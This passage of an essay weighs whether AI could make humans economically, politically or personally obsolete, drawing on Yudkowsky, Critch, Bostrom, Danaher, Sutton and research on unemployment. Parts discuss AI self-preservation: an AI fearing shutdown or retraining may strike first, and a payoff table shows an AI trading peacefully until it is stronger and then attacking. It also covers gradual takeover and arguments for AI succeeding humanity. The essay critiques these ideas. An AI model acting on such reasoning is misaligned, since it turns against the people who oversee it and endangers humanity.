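Another hope is that the universe is so large that AI systems would have no reason to bother with Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answered this in 2024. Yudkowsky helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would cost it very little. Earth's radius is about 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun about 149.6 million, so the fraction of sunlight that reaches it is

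(π × 6,371²) ÷ (4π × 149,600,000²) = about 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth about $170 billion, for $77. That is the same fraction of his wealth, and he would still say no. People don't necessarily have a reason to give something away just because it is a tiny part of what they own.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Arnault, because he couldn't give $77 to everyone who asked. Giving it to all 8 billion people would cost him more than $600 billion, whereas a superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. Even so, the argument that space is big doesn't show that Earth would be spared. A superintelligence with no interest in people would gain a little from taking Earth's sunlight and nothing from leaving it alone. Machines would also start out on Earth, where the factories, mines and power stations are, and might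 use its resources long before they built anything in space.

The small fraction does matter if the superintelligence cares about people even slightly, because keeping them alive would be among the things that take the fewest resources. But the size of the Sun doesn't give it a reason to keep them alive.

### Competing for the same land

Ecologists have a principle called competitive exclusion. If two species live in the same place and depend on the same limited resource, the one that uses it better will eventually drive out the other, even if its advantage is small. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, on the same food. Each did well alone, but when he grew them together, one always died out. When he paired the loser with a third species that fed in another part of the tube, both survived.

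People and machines both use land and energy, but only people need food, and they have little use for silicon. The principle therefore gives reason to worry about resources that both need and nobody can make more of, but no reason to expect machines to displace people everywhere.

Suppose, for illustration, that people own 99 percent of the world's wealth and AI systems own 1 percent. Both earn 10 percent a year on their wealth. The AI systems reinvest all their earnings, while people spend half of theirs on living expenses.

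| Years from now | People's wealth compared with today | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 99% |
| 50 | 11 times | 91% |
| 100 | 130 times | 49% |
| 200 | 17,000 times | 0.9% |

People become enormously rich in goods that machines can produce, but if farmland goes to the highest bidder, they could end up with less than a hundredth of it. A 50 percent tax on the AI systems' earnings, as the critic of gradual disempowerment suggests, would stop this shift by slowing the systems' growth to match people's. A law against AI systems owning anything, which is roughly the position today, would also stop it. The competition is dangerous only if people allow it or can no longer prevent it.

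Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how people might allow themselves to lose their share and their say. In their story, robots make such good friends that many countries give them legal rights and eventually the vote. Robots become the majority of workers, customers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and humans, now a poor minority, starve, though no one planned it.

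Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to avoid, not a prediction. Elsewhere Critch has estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually hand over control and die out as a result, in addition to the risk from other AI dangers. The story does show that extinction would not require a war, but it can't support a figure like that, because people would have to make one disastrous choice after another while they still had the power to refuse.

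### Law, trade and good will

Property law might protect people from AI systems as well as from one another. If there were many AI systems, they would need rules about who owned what, and a system might leave people's land alone because taking it could put its own property at risk. This assumes that no single system is strong enough to ignore the rest, and that the systems would not make an exception for humans. European settlers in North America had strict property laws among themselves, but took most of the continent from the people who lived there.

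The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that people would be safer if they gave AI systems some rights, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI system that has its own aims but no rights has reason to fear that people will switch it off or retrain it, so it may try to strike first. People, fearing this, may try to strike first too. If AI systems had rights, both sides would have something to lose by fighting.

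Suppose each side gains 3 points a year from peace and trade. A surprise attack brings the attacker 5 points in the first year but only 1 point in each later year, because the other side fights back.

| How long it lasts | Peace | Attack on a side that fights back | Attack on a side that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 years | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 years | 30 | 14 | 50 |

If both sides can fight and expect to deal with each other for more than two years, peace is better. If one side is helpless, the other does better by attacking, however long the relationship lasts. An AI system that expected to become much stronger could therefore trade peacefully for ten years and attack in the eleventh. As with comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade even when the stronger side would gain more by taking everything.

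Letting AI systems own property may make them less likely to attack, but it also increases a different danger, because owning property is what allows them to outgrow people in the farmland illustration. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots gain legal rights before they outnumber people as workers and voters. A government that let AI systems own property would need to tax that property, keep some land out of the market and deny the systems the vote.

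The remaining reply is that developers can build AI systems that value people for their own sake. It is the only reply that would still work if AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Developers would have to know how to give a system lasting values, be able to check that they had succeeded, and keep doing this work even when a rival could get ahead by skipping it. The values would also have to survive when AI systems design their successors. Current systems often behave as if they cared about their users, but a system's good behaviour while people can still correct it is limited evidence of how it would behave once they can't.

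People's treatment of gorillas offers some hope. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand now, because enough people wanted them to survive and paid for guards and vets. But the gorillas have no say in where the park ends and the farms begin. An AI system that cared about human welfare might look after people in much the same way. Anyone who also wants humans to keep their say would have to build in respect for their decisions, including some that the system thought were mistakes.

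## Would it be bad for humans to become obsolete?

"Progress" can mean growth in what people and their machines can do, or improvement in people's lives. A vaccine is progress in both senses, but a deadlier nerve gas is progress only in the first.

The argument that AI is progress, and that only a fool opposes progress, gets some of its force from changing the meaning of "progress" partway through. If the word means growing abilities, AGI would certainly be progress, but so is nerve gas, and it isn't foolish to oppose nerve gas. Opposing progress would be very strange if the word means better lives. But nobody can call AGI progress in that sense without first showing that it will make lives better, which is what the two sides disagree about.

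A defender of technological progress can reply that people's lives have long improved along with their abilities, so new abilities deserve the benefit of the doubt. In 1800 about four in ten children died before they were five, and today fewer than one in 25 do. But the gains reached ordinary people partly because employers and governments needed them, so the record is a weaker guide to a technology that might end that need.

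In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2026) argues that if AGI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. To decide, they need to know what they would lose if nobody needed them.

### Would people miss their jobs?

Danaher thinks that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that society should hasten its end. By work he means anything people do for pay or in the hope of pay, so a retired man digging his own garden isn't working. He argues that the system of employment harms many workers, including some who enjoy what they do, and that technology is making it worse. He points, for example, to unequal pay and the insecurity of finding work through apps. He told the Futures Podcast that he doesn't claim everyone hates their job.

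Standard economics takes a similarly low view of work. Commonplace's *Work Will Always Matter* describes the usual model, in which a person's happiness is

U = f(C, L),

where C is what she consumes and L is her leisure. Work appears only as the leisure she gives up to pay for things. The best possible life would be to have everything and never work.

Lottery winners can come close to a life without work, but most of them don't choose it. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies from the United States and Sweden in which 85 to 89 percent of winners kept working. In one American study, the average prize was worth $7.2 million in today's money, and even those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours.

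The winners seem to have wanted less work and more control over it, which gives some support to Danaher's complaint but not to his remedy. However, their friends and neighbours still went to work every day, and the winners might have chosen differently if hardly anyone had a job.

### What the unemployed lose

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed and left nearly everyone unemployed. People there had more free time than before but did less with it. Blanc (2026) reports in *Si l'IA remplace le travail, comment être heureux?* that they lost track of the days, walked more slowly and stopped reading newspapers, even free ones. Jahoda's team also found that women, who still had homes to run on very little money, kept more of their old routine than men did.

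Jahoda later concluded that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status, and regular activity. She thought losing these was the main reason unemployment made people miserable. The psychologist David Fryer thought the main cause was instead lack of money, which leaves people unable to plan or do much about their situation.

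Marienthal can't show whether the villagers suffered from losing their wages or from losing the other benefits of work, because they lost both at once. Chan and colleagues describe an Australian study that compared the two explanations. Financial strain best predicted how unemployed people felt. Status, daily structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. Blanc cites a 2023 meta-analysis in which all five non-financial factors predicted mental health. Researchers still disagree about which of these factors matter, but the evidence is against money being the whole explanation.

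Evidence from Denmark supports this. Workers there who lost their jobs when factories closed were 79 percent more likely to die in that year, and still 11 percent more likely 20 years later. Denmark supports its unemployed generously, so a secure income might not prevent all of the harm.

The harm of being out of work doesn't always show in people's mood. Some research finds that unemployed people feel about as cheerful from day to day as people with jobs, because they spend more time on things they enjoy. But they are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

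Diario Panorama's *Los trabajadores humanos perderán más que su salario* describes a study of Germans reaching retirement age. Clemens Hetschko and his colleagues used it to separate the effect of status from the other effects of having a job. People who had jobs were about as satisfied with life after retiring as before. People who had been unemployed for a long time became noticeably more satisfied, although their days hardly changed. The researchers think this happened because retiring moved them from a status that people look down on to a respectable one.

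Whether people choose to retire also matters a great deal. In one study, about 70 percent of retirees felt much the same throughout the transition to retirement, and most of the others felt worse at first and then recovered. But the 20 to 30 percent of retirees who say that illness, redundancy or family duties forced them to retire tend to do badly.

| Group | What changes | How they fare |
|---|---|---|
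| Workers who lose their jobs | Less money and status, against their will | Life satisfaction and health fall |
| People who choose to retire | Less money, but a respectable position | Mostly about the same |
| People forced to retire | Less money, against their will | Often worse |
| Long-term unemployed people who reach retirement age | A more respectable position | More satisfied |
| Lottery winners | Much more money | Most keep working |

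Much of the harm of losing work comes from poverty, low status and lack of choice, which depend on how a society treats people without jobs. For instance, a government could lower the retirement age as machines took over more work, so that people could stop working without losing status. The worst arrangement is one in which machines displace some people while everyone else still judges them by whether they have a job. If AI is causing the fall in hiring of young Americans, they are an early example of this.

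Some of the harm might remain. Retirement seems to speed up the decline of memory and reasoning, and it slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, though people leaving exhausting jobs often gain purpose. Volunteering helps with both, and older people benefit from as little as an hour or two a week. But a volunteer at a food bank knows that somebody needs her. If machines could run the food bank better without her, she might not get the same benefit, and nobody has studied people in that position.

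### When no effort is needed

In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well. He calls this world "post-instrumental" because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom separates two problems, according to a review by the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024). Shallow redundancy is the end of paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with it by learning to use leisure well, for example through sport, art, conversation and the study of nature. Deep redundancy is the end of any need for effort, including effort on oneself. People would not need to exercise, because tiny robots could condition their muscles while they slept, or to study, because a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brains. The Independent reports that Bostrom thinks purpose becomes a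 real challenge when implants can produce the satisfaction of a leisure activity without the activity.

Danaher's fear that automation will make people passive doesn't depend on such technology. His example is the film *WALL-E*, in which robots run a spaceship while its obese passengers float in chairs, watching screens. He also worries that people will not understand the machines they rely on, and that the machines will distract and manipulate them.

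Danaher considers two responses to human obsolescence. People could merge with machines to remain useful, but he thinks this would be risky and perhaps not very pleasant. He prefers that people withdraw into "virtual" worlds, which for him include many activities with made-up goals, such as chess, even when it is played on a wooden board.

Bostrom is also optimistic, mainly because life could be full of pleasure and beauty, and AI could set people interesting challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He also disputes the idea that a meaningful life must produce something of value. A person who loves and appreciates what is good might have a meaningful life even if she adds nothing to it, and she would have more time for this than people do now. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning, or defend his theory of meaning against its rivals,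 so readers can't tell whether the pleasure would make up for the loss.

Others object that such a life would be selfish. Bostrom said in an interview that young children and healthy retired people often live well without working. The AI Philosopher replies in *Nick Bostrom's AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me* that children can play only because adults work, and that everyone should contribute in turn. This is right about the present, because someone who never contributes leaves his share of the work to other people. But if machines do all the work and don't mind, nobody has to do his share for him. The better part of the objection is that people want to give something to others, and would be worse off if they had nothing to give.

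But they probably would have something, because the value of some acts depends on who does them. An essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center asks what anyone gains by having AI write a "sincere" apology. A machine might choose better words, but the person who was hurt wants the other person to be sorry. It also matters who keeps a promise or sits with a dying friend. People would still need to do these things even if Bostrom's robots made nearly all human skill unnecessary.

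### Chess and Go after the machines won

Players of chess and the board game Go already have to live with artificial purpose, since machines now play both games much better than they do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, by four games to one. In the second game it made a move that commentators at first thought was a mistake. Its developers calculated that a human would choose that move about once in 10,000 times.

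Professional Go players got better after programs surpassed them. Shin, Kim and colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that the quality of play had changed little for decades before it rose (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). Professionals also tried new moves more often, and the new moves were better than before. They weren't only memorising the programs' moves. Chess has done well too, and the largest chess website now has more than 200 million members.

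Lee retired in 2019. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. He had grown up thinking of Go as an art, and he no longer enjoyed it in the same way.

AlphaGo changed much less for nearly everyone else. An amateur always knew that thousands of people could beat her, so she loses nothing when a machine can too. Most people are already worse than somebody else at everything they do, and they don't find life pointless. Being surpassed probably hurts most for people whose goal was to be the best.

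The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. This is why people keep playing games that machines play better. But a doctor looking for a cure for cancer wants the cure. If a machine could find it within a week, she couldn't justify spending another ten years looking for it herself, just for the challenge, while patients died. Chess and Go are therefore good evidence that people can enjoy difficult things nobody needs, but poor evidence about work people value for its results.

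### Measuring people against machines

In 1956 the German philosopher Günther Anders published a book whose title means *The Obsolescence of Human Beings*. He described visiting an exhibition of new technology with a friend who went quiet and hid his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to show beside the machines. Anders called this Promethean shame. People make a machine, admire how exact it is, then feel ashamed that they were born rather than designed. Anders thought part of the harm came from people judging themselves by the machine's standard. He would probably have seen Danaher's plan to merge people with machines as giving in to that shame.

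The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, makes a similar complaint about the word "superhuman". At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of losing control to superhuman AI, how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or the ability to reflect on itself could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks that calling such a system superhuman teaches people to overlook what they most value about being human. She agrees with Bengio that powerful and unreliable AI systems are dangerous.

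Vallor's point is that people are more than problem-solvers, so it isn't refuted by the fact that AI systems have become far better at solving problems since 2024. But their progress does limit what her argument can show. A company that needs a contract translated doesn't care whether the translator can feel joy, and a machine doesn't need to be conscious to take over a power station. Anders and Vallor give a translator good reason not to feel worthless if a program replaces her, but no reason to expect to keep her job.

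### Replacing humanity on purpose

Some people think AI should eventually replace humanity. Moravec, who expected robot industries to price humans out of existence, did not think this would be a tragedy. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would support their ageing parents for a while and then go their own way as the parents faded out.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to invent reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, holds a similar view. Sutton, in *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says that people should embrace it with courage and pride. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking that succession will happen:

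1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good, just as old age can be inevitable without being good. The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Sutton counts humans who have enhanced themselves with technology as possible successors. The first premise also may not hold forever, since governments that agree on little else have agreed to ban biological weapons.

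Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming succession. He says humanity's record is poor, so people should be open to change. He thinks they can choose to see AI systems as their children and be proud of them. He also asks people to take the point of view of the universe, which began with dust and stars, then produced life, and is now producing minds designed by other minds. Here he is using "progress" in yet another sense, to mean that the universe gets better as intelligence grows, whoever has it.

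Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them reassuring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. He added that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in 1900 should still have asked what would replace him. Patel thinks people should give AI systems good values, as parents do with children, without trying to plan everything the systems will do. Sutton doubted whether there are values everyone shares.

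Intelligence alone doesn't make a successor worth having. If the machines felt nothing, they might fill the galaxy with magnificent cities in which nobody was ever happy. In an earlier book, Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. Vallor is certain that today's systems feel nothing, but other philosophers are less sure, and there is no agreed test for feeling in machines. Anyone who replaced humanity with machines would risk losing everything that matters, because nobody can yet tell whether the machines would feel anything. Daniel Faggella at least takes the issue seriously in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, a podcast episode with Sutton from his series on what would make a successor "worthy".

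Another objection is that nobody has asked the people AI would replace whether they agree to it. Sutton himself told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed on people. But if succession is inevitable, it will happen even to those who refuse it. A vote wouldn't solve the problem, because a majority has no right to give away the lives of the rest.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a better moral argument from Sutton, who warns against keeping powerful AI systems as slaves. If such systems can suffer or have aims of their own, it could be very wrong to create them and force them to serve. But people who can't look after a child properly have a reason to wait before having one, rather than a reason to give the child their house. Likewise, the danger of mistreating AI systems is a reason not to build ones that might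 have feelings until people know how to live with them.

### Which kinds of obsolescence are bad in themselves?

To separate what would be bad about obsolescence in itself from what would be bad only if society handled it poorly, we can imagine a society that handles it as well as possible. Everyone has a generous and secure income, nobody looks down on people without jobs, and there are plenty of interesting things to do.

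In that world, economic obsolescence would do little harm. A few people would miss their old jobs badly, as Lee misses Go, but many more would be glad to leave theirs. Danaher is right that this could be an improvement. Under present arrangements, obsolescence would be a disaster, because most people depend on their jobs for income and much of their status.

Political obsolescence would still be bad. People whose rulers didn't need them could live well only while the rulers wanted them to. Some philosophers compare this to the position of a slave whose master never beats him, who is still a slave because the master could start tomorrow. Sutton replies that most people have little influence already. One vote rarely matters, but a hundred million votes can remove a government, and people without that collective power would have no way to fix political arrangements that went wrong.

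Whether the end of the human species would be bad depends largely on how it happened. If machines killed people or starved them out, that would be terrible, however splendid the machines were. If people freely chose over many centuries to have fewer children, and left behind conscious machines that were kind and happy, nobody would have been wronged. Something might still be lost, since many people value human families, languages and jokes for their own sake and want them to exist in a thousand years. Moravec and Sutton evidently mind this loss less, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

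Complete obsolescence in the personal sense would be bad in itself, because even a rich and respected person loses something important if nothing she does matters to anyone. Good arrangements could make up for losing a particular skill, but not for this loss. But machines that are better than people at everything might not cause it. A daughter wants her tired father to read her bedtime stories, even though a machine may already read them more expressively than he does.
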